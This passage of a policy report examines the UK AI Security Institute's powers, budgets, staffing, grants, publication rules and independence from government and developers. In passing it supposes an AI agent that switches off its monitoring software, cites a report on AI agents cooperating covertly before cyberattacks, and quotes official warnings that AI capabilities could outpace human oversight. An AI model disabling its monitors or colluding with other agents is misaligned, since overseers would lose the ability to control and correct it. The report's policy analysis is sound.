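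AISI has no statutory power to see models. The committee calls its work "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. The events of September support the warning.

The committee also found that the UK has no independent verification of developers' safety claims. Access alone would not provide it. METR saw the evidence at Anthropic, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking how METR interpreted it. A law on verification would have to specify who may see the evidence as well as who may run the tests.

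Finally, the government has no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee points out that cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI had found Mythos too dangerous for anyone to use and Anthropic had disagreed, Anthropic's view would have prevailed.

Closing one of these gaps would not close the others. If developers had to give AISI every new model three weeks before launch, ministers still could not act on a warning. If ministers could halt a launch but AISI had no access to the model, ministers would have to guess when to use that power.

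British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Parliament could set conditions for offering a model in the UK, but a company might prefer to launch elsewhere first. If the company's own government told it not to share a model, it might have to obey.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sees AISI as a source of expertise and stresses that it "is not a regulator". The committee wants to protect the institute's ability to attract talent and companies' cooperation with it. It argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable. Under that division, a regulator would be a separate body that relied on AISI's evidence.

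### The government's position

The government has so far avoided committing itself. In a letter to the committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

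The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November and proposed four international guardrails for AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would be able to check how developers manage those risks. People would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and AI would serve the public good. Burnham wants other countries to agree to these guardrails when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

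Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", as METR's staff were at Anthropic. Byrne brought up Anthropic's redactions and asked whether the companies would really accept such principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had themselves said intervention was needed. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

For now, these are proposals to other governments and requests to companies. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but the announcement included no power to demand access to a model or stop a release. The government wants much of what the committee wants but has not said it will require it by law.

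### Whether testers should also enforce

If Parliament creates new powers, it will have to decide who holds them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that could oversee developers and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends making AISI independent, but as a technical body that does not regulate.

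The main advantage of making AISI a regulator as well as a tester is that developers could not end its work by refusing access, so it could be blunter about what it found. Irving told TIME that AISI has to stay on good terms with the companies as long as its access is purely voluntary. A tester in that position has a reason to be tactful about one model so that it can examine the next. A single body could also act on a dangerous result at once, without having to convince a regulator that had not seen the tests.

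Opponents of such powers worry that companies would be less candid with AISI. At present an engineer can tell AISI that a safeguard is unreliable and ask for help fixing it. If AISI could fine the company, the engineer would probably have to consult a lawyer first. AISI might then have fewer useful conversations with engineers, even if it saw more documents.

Enforcement would also add procedure, which Araujo and colleagues were glad the first institutes had avoided. Researchers who came to run experiments would spend part of their time preparing evidence for court, and some potential recruits might prefer to work elsewhere. The science would suffer too, because a regulator that had fined a company based on a test would find it awkward to admit later that the test was flawed. Evaluation methods are still changing, so AISI needs to be able to admit such mistakes easily.

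The worry about candour is reasonable, but voluntary cooperation has not produced full candour either. Anthropic gave METR access but then redacted most of the best evidence, and it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A law on access matters most when openness does not suit developers, because that is when they are least open.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI become less dependent on early access by helping British testing firms meet high standards and by studying ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This work would still be valuable if access stopped again, but it would not show ministers what an unreleased model can do.

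Aviation offers a better compromise. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require people to hand over evidence, but it works to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority separately regulates airlines. Parliament could similarly give AISI a legal right to test models before release, and have a separate regulator punish refusals and halt dangerous launches.

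Developers would know that AISI still had to pass its most serious findings to the regulator. But Parliament could limit this duty to findings above a published threshold of danger, and bar the regulator from issuing fines based on findings below it. An engineer could then discuss an ordinary fault with AISI without exposing the company to a penalty.

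## Staff, budgets, computing and research grants

Testing a frontier model in the weeks before its launch takes specialists, computers and money. AISI has far more money than the US center. The Alan Turing Institute has an income not much lower than AISI's budget but spreads it over many more subjects.

### Budgets

The task force that became AISI started in 2023 with £100 million, which was start-up money for more than one year. If it lasted from April 2023 to March 2025, AISI and its predecessor had about £50 million a year. TIME reported in January 2025 that the £100 million was around ten times the American institute's budget, which overstates the ratio because the American figure was annual.

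The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) has since allotted AISI annual budgets of £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, the 2029-30 budget would buy about 16% less than the 2025-26 one.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year in total.

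The US center receives $10 million a year (about £7.5 million), about the same as in 2024. ABC News says this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which matches AISI's £60 million and so excludes the new money. ABC also calls the center "tiny" and reports that staff have left. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 33 people but no computing.

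| Body | Period | Total | Per year | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and its predecessor | From 2023 | £100m | About £50m, if it lasted two years | Start-up |
| AISI | 2025-26 | £66m | £66m | Research and operations |
| AISI | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £240m | £60m | Current operations |
| AISI, extra money | Announced October 2026 | £120m | £40m, if spread over three years | Testing, research and standards |
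| US center | 2026 | $10m | $10m | The center's own allocation |
| Turing, core grant | Five years from 2024 | £100m | £20m on average | Mainly running costs |
| Turing, all income | Year to March 2025 | £49m | £49m | Core grant, defence work and research projects |

These figures are not fully comparable. AISI's budget excludes the cost of building the public supercomputers the institute uses, and the American figure leaves out testing by other agencies, such as the National Security Agency. The Turing passes some of its income on to partner institutions.

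AISI is small by the standards of British science. Its £60 million for 2026-27 is less than 1% of the £9.2 billion that DSIT plans to give UKRI, the main public funder of research, and less than half of what DSIT plans to spend on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for quantities such as time and mass. The companies whose models AISI tests are much larger. According to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion, so it spent the equivalent of AISI's annual budget about every two and a half days. Much of that pays for training models and running them for customers, but a budget of that size also lets Anthropic outbid AISI for almost anyone both want to hire.

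AISI's £120 million was part of a package that Reuters put at around £600 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, gave a figure of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms in the Budget four days later. Most of the money went to other bodies and projects:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats
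- £130 million for two cyber-defence projects, one of which will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million to invest in British AI companies, and another £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts
- £23 million for research on AI's economic effects, a subject that is not on AISI's list

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work. The maximum is twice what the government is spending on the new laboratory, but the credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, because the companies set the price. The laboratory will need biologists who understand machine learning, and AISI is trying to hire the same people.

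### Pay

Ordinary civil service salaries are too low to attract many of the people AI companies also want to hire, so AISI adds a "technical allowance" to its salaries. In August 2026 it advertised a job studying AI models that design proteins and interpret genomes, with five levels of pay from £65,000 to £145,000. At the lowest level, the civil service base salary was £39,850 and the allowance was £25,150 to £35,150. At the highest, the allowance made up almost half of the total. The job is outside the usual civil service pay framework for digital specialists, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

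Two months earlier, the Alan Turing Institute had advertised for a researcher to study how attackers might use AI, at £45,505 to £51,465. Both jobs are in London, involve designing experiments on AI and dangerous capabilities, and require the same high level of security vetting. The midpoint of AISI's lowest level is £70,000, 44% more than the Turing's midpoint of £48,485. Without the allowance, the AISI researcher would earn £5,655 less than the Turing's minimum.

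AISI wanted strong machine-learning skills, which the Turing welcomed but did not require, so part of the pay gap is the price of those skills. AISI's offer is also slightly less generous than it looks, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. At the lowest level, the contribution is about £11,500 a year, compared with about £20,300 if it applied to the full £70,000.

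The Turing's salary range is close to what London universities pay researchers a few years after their PhDs. The Turing's more senior research posts paid up to £89,633 in 2026. AISI's allowance therefore gives it a clear advantage over universities, but frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more than either institute, often with shares as well.

AISI has still recruited from those companies. AI Security Institute's *About* lists a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, who had worked at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. AISI advertises jobs with early access to models, influence over policy and freedom from "product pressure", which a developer cannot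 easily match.

Keeping senior people may be harder. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. A few departures are normal for a young organisation, but AISI has only a little over a hundred technical staff, so losing one person who knows how to run a particular test can delay that test.

### Contracts, vetting and speed of hiring

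The Alan Turing Institute offered a two-year contract for a security researcher and, in 2026, a 12-month contract for a research engineer. Short contracts are common in universities because research grants end. They make it easy to close a project, but someone on a 12-month contract may have to start looking for another job after six months. A government institute that repeats the same tests on each new model needs people who stay longer.

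AISI accepts applications for its biology job on a rolling basis. After the written application, candidates complete a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews. The process can still move quickly because no outside panel has to meet.

Vetting is slower. The job requires Security Check clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years, and Developed Vetting, which typically requires around ten. An expert who moved to the UK last year would therefore probably not qualify. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for other technical roles and sponsor their visas, and some of its jobs need no vetting.

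The Turing has the same problem in its defence work, where government partners restrict some posts according to applicants' nationality, place of birth and foreign connections. These restrictions result from the secrecy of the work rather than government employment, so moving the work to a university would not make hiring easier.

### What public supercomputers allow

AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion in total. The programme includes the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that the government funds for AI research and plans to expand twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government has also promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, which scientists at all UK universities will be able to use, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Academics can therefore use some of the same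 machines as AISI, but they usually have to apply for time and wait.

An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. Holding them takes at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes some additional memory. A university group that owns one server with eight such chips cannot run the full model on it. The group can rent chips, use a smaller model, or compress the weights, though the compressed model may behave slightly differently.

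More chips also save time. If a set of experiments takes 100,000 chip-hours, a group with 16 chips would need about 260 days, and developers would have released newer models by then. With 2,000 chips, AISI could finish in 50 hours, soon enough to warn officials about a powerful open-weight model in the week of its release.

Public supercomputers are less useful for testing closed models, which run on the developers' machines. AISI still uses its own computing to prepare for these tests, for instance to train models that grade answers or to develop automated attacks on safeguards.

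### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also pays academics to do research that its own staff lack the time for or are less suited to. In 2024 it planned its first programme with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, as announced in its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. It later chose 20 projects on how AI might cause failures across systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Academics and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* allows two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks for improving the proposal and up to four weeks for a decision. Applicants could therefore have an answer within about ten weeks,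 much sooner than for most research grants.

The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. The £27 million available works out to an average of about £450,000 per project.

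The work is more varied than AISI's own testing. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A minister could not use this research to judge whether next month's model is safe to release, but it might make later models safer.

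#### Who pays and who chooses

The British government leads the Alignment Project, whose other funders include Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Some grants come through partners. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers had received theirs from a Canadian programme.

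AISI sets applicants two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants decide how to approach these questions and can suggest other relevant topics. Shortlisted applicants have four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an AISI "research sponsor". According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a panel that excludes these sponsors makes the final assessment, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

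This gives academics more freedom than a contract for a particular test, but less than an ordinary research grant on a subject of their choice. Letting funders apply their own criteria is somewhat risky when they are AI companies, which may prefer research that improves their products to research that embarrasses them. The risk is smaller for alignment than for evaluations, because a company and the public both benefit from models that do what people intend.

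#### What recipients owe

A successful applicant signs an agreement that is usually not negotiable. The main terms in AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) are:

- **Reporting:** Recipients typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, report on milestones and submit a final report.
- **Payment:** Funders normally pay each month after the work is done, and cover all eligible costs.
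- **Ownership:** Recipients own what they invent, but the project can use it anywhere without paying and can let others do so.
- **Publication:** Any limits depend on the funder and the type of project, and recipients may have to check before they publish.

The case-by-case rule on publication is reasonable for research that could help an attacker, but it puts junior academics at a disadvantage because they may not know at the start whether a year's work will lead to a paper.

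AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while those with other funders could last up to two years. Four months is short for a university, where hiring a researcher can take that long. When applicants raised this, AISI told them they could include recruitment time in their plans.

The programme has also been less regular than academics might want. In February 2026 AISI expected to open a second round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still planned other grants for academics. A group that hired someone in the hope of a second award would have needed other funding.

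### Whether AISI drains talent from universities

When AISI hires an academic for 44% more than the Turing pays, a university may lose a teacher and supervisor as well as a researcher. Universities lost less when academics became Turing fellows, because fellows kept their main university posts. AISI's biology job requires at least nine working days a fortnight, which leaves at most one for other work.

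The grants partly make up for this. They pay university researchers' salaries and come with computing and advice that many groups could not otherwise get. The Alignment Project's awards, at about £450,000 each, are large enough to employ a small team for a year or two. They also let some academics work on AISI's problems without leaving their universities.

But the grants do little to train new people. The Alignment Project does not cover training costs. It can pay a PhD student to work on a project, but it is not meant to fund a whole doctorate. DSIT announced in *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* that it has set aside £2 million for each of two new AI laboratories to hire at least ten doctoral students. At that rate, up to £200,000 per student, the Alignment Project's £27 million could have paid for about 135 students.

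The universities that lose staff may not be the ones that receive grants. The 60 projects are in eight countries, and some of the best-known are at American universities. This makes sense if AISI wants the best research, because a method that makes models safer is useful wherever it was invented, but it does not help a British department that needs someone to teach machine learning.

The loss to universities is probably smaller than the number of academics AISI hires, because some of them would otherwise have gone to AI companies, which pay more and may not let them publish. AISI has also brought people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind into the public sector. It has just over a hundred technical staff, so it takes far fewer researchers than the industry does.

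Training new researchers is mainly UKRI's job, and its AI strategy has £1.6 billion over four years, more than six times AISI's four-year budget before the extra £120 million. AISI could still do more to replace the people it hires, by using some of the extra money to fund full doctorates at British universities and by letting more of its staff teach for a day or two a week.

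## Who directs the work and who sees the results

When an academic joins AISI, officials and ministers become the first readers of her work, and they need to know whether to act on the results.

### A finding's route to the public

Suppose a university researcher and an AISI researcher each discover that a widely used AI agent can switch off the software that monitors it. The university researcher probably chose the question herself and persuaded a funder to pay for the work. Ministers set the overall research budget but usually don't make such choices. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in evidence to the House of Commons that UKRI was responsible for deciding in detail where research money goes and that "it is not for me personally to do that."

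The university researcher would normally warn the developer, allow time for a fix and then post her paper online. Her head of department could not ordinarily stop her, but a company that had funded the study might be able to delay publication, because some research contracts let the sponsor read a draft first.

At the AI Security Institute (AISI), ministers approve the list of risks and the staff choose projects within it. *Our Research Agenda* explains the staff's choices. This arrangement goes back to the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose leaders called it "a start-up inside government" with a mission from the prime minister.

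The AISI researcher would tell the developer and officials about the flaw. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in January that AISI shares evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. In another answer, the government said AISI's findings would also inform existing regulators (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). Many people may therefore know about the flaw before the public does.

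No law obliges AISI to publish its results, so the public may never hear of them. A developer may object that a report would reveal trade secrets, and a security official may object that it would help attackers. A minister may want to avoid a dispute with a company that is about to invest in the country. Secrecy is sometimes right, since publishing instructions for switching off an AI system's monitor would put every customer at risk until the developer fixes the flaw. Once the fix is released, that reason for secrecy no longer applies, but a minister may still want to avoid the dispute.

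AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute, still publishes a good deal. In less than three weeks of May and June 2026, it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, a benchmark based on how people ask an AI about its identity, and an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Ministers sometimes help to present the work. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in the government's announcement of the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report showed "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI".

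Parliament also hears about AISI largely through ministers. Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed of its work. Committees can question the scientists directly. At its hearing *Large language models* (2023), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce alongside Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute. But under the government's rules, civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers, not for themselves as academics do.

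Journalists can request AISI's documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's exemptions for national security, commercial interests and policymaking together cover much of what AISI learns.

| | University researcher | AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The researcher, within the terms of a grant | Staff, within a list that ministers approve | Staff, within tasks that the commerce secretary sets |
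| Who usually hears first? | The developer, if there is a flaw to fix, and then other researchers | The developer and officials | The developer and officials |
| Who can hold it back? | A sponsor or developer, if a contract allows it | Ministers, or a developer under its access agreement | The administration, or a developer under its access agreement |
| What does the public see? | Usually a paper | Research papers, trend reports and some test results | Guidance and assessments of Chinese models, but apparently little on leading American ones since June 2026 |

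### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On Saturday 28 November 2026, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were about the pace of progress. The next day he received the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026).

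The directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. They raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with no people involved. Their main conclusion, which they introduced with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", was that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further passage, in which the directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

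The letter also included AISI's measurements of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of these tasks, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Tasks become about 2.8 times longer in a year if the doubling time is eight months, compared with about 5.3 times longer in a year and 28 times longer in two years if it is five months.

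These figures are good evidence that AI's hacking ability is improving at a faster rate, but weaker evidence about oversight, because they do not measure how well people can monitor or restrain the models. The directors used their own judgement to draw conclusions about oversight from the figures, which is presumably why they stressed their uncertainty.

Much of the science was already public. AISI had reported on its blog months earlier that the doubling was speeding up, though it noted that its set of cyber tests was "narrow". Its report on whether oversight would become harder came out in May. An academic could have written both, but the prime minister would have been much less likely to read an academic's conclusions aloud in Parliament the day after receiving them.

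Burnham did this on the Monday, before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham read out two passages, including one in which the directors state their own uncertainty, and said he would make the letter public that afternoon. He then set out the four principles he wants other countries to adopt as guardrails.

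As people repeated the letter's message, they stated it more confidently. After reading out the passage on recursive self-improvement, Burnham said that this prospect had apparently "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript these are the prime minister's own words, but the Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed them to the letter. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". By the next day, a headline said AI would soon operate without human control. Anyone could compare these versions with what the scientists wrote, because Burnham had published the letter rather than only summarising it.

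#### What the letter changed

The prime minister announced that he will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. He offered other countries AISI's help with the safety of frontier models, and said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He hopes to turn the four principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These plans give AISI a bigger diplomatic role than it had a week earlier.

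The letter probably did not cause all this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and Byrne's committee had called for stronger powers on 18 November. A cyberattack, which the government suspects AI tools made possible, had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims being quicker to suspect AI.

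The timing also suggests preparation. The letter arrived on a Sunday, and by the following afternoon the government had a new committee, four principles and an international plan. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. His office may well have known what AISI would write, or even asked for the letter. If so, the letter gave scientific authority to a policy the government was already preparing, which is a normal and useful role for government scientists.

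But the prime minister decided when to publish the letter, and he could have kept it private. The public sees only the warnings that ministers release, much as officials see only the test results that a developer chooses to report. Readers can't tell from one published letter how many others stayed private, but it does show that AISI's directors were willing to put an alarming conclusion in writing and sign it.

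### What the American center stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the US center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to another newspaper, which cited several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking the center to explain. According to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House was also keeping its testing framework private. Outsiders could therefore see neither the results of the government's tests nor the rules for them.

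Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an AP story that ABC News carried on 8 November. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. AP also found that the center still had no permanent head, so the director of NIST was running it as well as his own agency.

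The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. It replied with a statement that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology. The statement neither confirms nor denies the new reporting line, so that claim still relies on two unnamed sources. There is stronger evidence for the vacancy and the questions from Congress.

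NIST still lists the center's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 among its news, and the center is taking comments on its draft guide to measuring uplift, so AP's finding that the center has "stopped publishing its research" seems a little too broad. The center appears to have stopped publishing mainly on the leading American models. A hospital comparing one of those with a Chinese model can then read about only the Chinese model's weaknesses, so the reports together could mislead it even if each is accurate.

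There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks would help criminals choose one. AISI's report on Mythos reduced this problem by giving success rates and only a general description of the simulated attack. This helped defenders judge how worried to be without teaching anyone how to carry out the attack.

AP contrasted AI testing with car safety testing, in which federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. The agency that runs the crash tests is also part of the executive branch, and its findings can hurt manufacturers' sales. American government scientists can evidently publish unwelcome results about American products when publishing is an established part of their job.

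Critics of the new reporting line worry that the White House could alter or soften the center's findings. But the reported order to stop publishing came months before AP learned of the arrangement, when the center still answered through the Commerce Department, so keeping it there would not have preserved its reports. AISI is also close to its head of government, who published its warning within a day. Some people told AP that a president who took an interest in the center might give it more attention and money.

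The informality of the American center's relationship with the White House is more worrying than its closeness. The British government announced AISI's transfer, so MPs know which minister to question. If the American center answers to the Commerce Department on paper and to the White House in practice, each can tell Congress that the other made a decision. The center also lacks a permanent director, and the person running it has another full-time job, which makes it harder to object to a bad instruction.

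### How easily a government can move an institute

In a single announcement on 22 July 2026, Burnham, who had just become prime minister, broke up DSIT, the technology department that had been home to the institute since AISI was founded. *Machinery of Government changes* assigns AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office. Science and digital services went to two other departments.

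Placing AISI at the centre of government makes sense for its security work, because several departments need that work. The Home Office deals with crime, the Ministry of Defence with weapons and the health department with attacks on hospitals. AISI can reach all of them from the centre, and it no longer depends on a science minister to carry an urgent warning to the prime minister.

The Cabinet Office also has to get civil servants to use more AI, and a new AI Taskforce beside it is supposed to "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. If AISI found a serious flaw in an assistant that its host had chosen and 100,000 officials had just begun to use, the host would have some reason to hope the finding stayed private. DSIT had a similar conflict because it promoted the AI industry, but it was responsible for less of the state's own use of AI.

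Jade Leung's roles show how closely the testers now work with policymakers. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She had already combined the jobs of AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Someone in both roles can explain a finding to policymakers the same day, but she may later have to oversee tests of whether a policy she advised on is working.

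Dunlop calls the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She says that new IT, aligning salaries and lost productivity can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in a reorganisation. The AI minister now splits his time between two departments. Dunlop objects to the break-up as a whole, and AISI may have suffered less than most of DSIT because it moved as one team. On 30 November, the page on AISI's website with the letter to Burnham still listed AISI as part of the abolished department.

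#### What a statute would protect

A British prime minister can reorganise departments without a new act of Parliament. The government has to use a legal order to transfer a power that an act has given to a particular minister. AISI has no powers of its own, so it needed no such order, and ministers could also close it without an act or an order.

The US center is in a similar position. NIST exists under an act of Congress, but the center inside it does not, so a commerce secretary could rename the center and rewrite its tasks. The House bill to establish the center in law would make it harder to abolish but could not by itself make it effective, because an administration can leave the director's post empty or ask Congress for less money.

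Ministers have less direct control over the Alan Turing Institute. They cannot rename a charity or move it to another department, but they can put it under severe pressure by threatening its grant, as Peter Kyle did in 2025.

Official statistics offer a better model for government scientists. A 2007 act set up the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament, not to a minister. Ministers may see some figures up to 24 hours before release, but they cannot block the release of embarrassing ones. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI as they measure inflation, and Britain publishes its inflation figures on a fixed date.

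Parliament could adapt this for AISI. Ministers would need longer than a day, because hospitals and banks may have to repair their systems before attackers learn of a weakness. The law could require AISI to publish a summary of each major test within, say, 90 days, unless a minister confidentially gave a committee of MPs a reason for delaying it. The rule should cover test results but not private advice. Directors might write more cautiously if they knew every letter would become public, and ministers need to hear worrying guesses before anyone can prove them.

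### Independence from AI companies

A law on publication would not reduce AISI's dependence on developers. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A university department that lost access to one company's product could study another, but AISI exists to test the most advanced models, and only a few companies make them.

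The rest of the government also deals with the same companies. In February 2025, on the day Kyle announced AISI's new name, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. Ministers who want a company's investment, products and cooperation with safety tests have reasons to avoid a public quarrel with it. AISI's scientists may run a test independently and still depend on those ministers to publish the results.

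Gifts can create a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for the government's biosecurity work. The credits do not go to AISI, and they may support valuable research. But a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's models will find it expensive to switch, and AISI may later have to report that those models are unsafe. The laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping its software compatible with other companies' models.

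#### Staff who move between them

AISI recruits from the companies it tests because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Someone who has built a safeguard at OpenAI may know where similar safeguards tend to fail. She may also have friends there, own shares, or have picked up the company's assumptions about which risks are serious. Shares are the easiest problem to handle, since AISI can make her sell them or keep her off tests that could affect their value. Assumptions are harder to correct, and hiring some people from universities and security agencies probably helps more than any rule.

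People also move from government to AI companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In her letter, which the House of Commons published, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information being shared, even by accident, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal.

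ARIA is separate from AISI, but her last question applies to both. Stepping aside works when a conflict affects one decision in twenty. But an AISI head of testing who was negotiating for a job at one of the three or four leading developers would have to step aside from a large share of the institute's work.

The government already requires senior civil servants to get approval for some outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. It could bar AISI's staff from working for any frontier developer for the same period, but many of the best candidates would then refuse to join. A more practical rule would require staff to report job talks with a developer at once and stop working on its models. Staff who leave to join a company they had tested could first wait six months on full pay. For someone on AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000, that would cost about £72,500 plus pension contributions,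 which is cheap if it makes the institute's findings easier to trust.

### What protects academics

British academics have more legal protection than civil servants when they say something unwelcome. The Education Reform Act 1988 led universities to adopt rules that protect staff who question accepted ideas or voice unpopular opinions. Universities in England also have a newer statutory duty to protect academic freedom. Publishing a paper that attacks the government's AI policy falls within a lecturer's job, but an AISI official who did so without permission would probably break the Civil Service Code, which requires political impartiality.

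Charity law protects the institution because trustees have to pursue the charity's own purposes and may not run it simply to carry out government policy. Research also counts as charitable only if the public can benefit from the useful results, so a university cannot normally keep them secret forever. This gives academic institutes something close to the publication rule that AISI lacks. Trustees can still accept a funder's priorities if these fit the charity's purposes, as the Turing's trustees did with national resilience.

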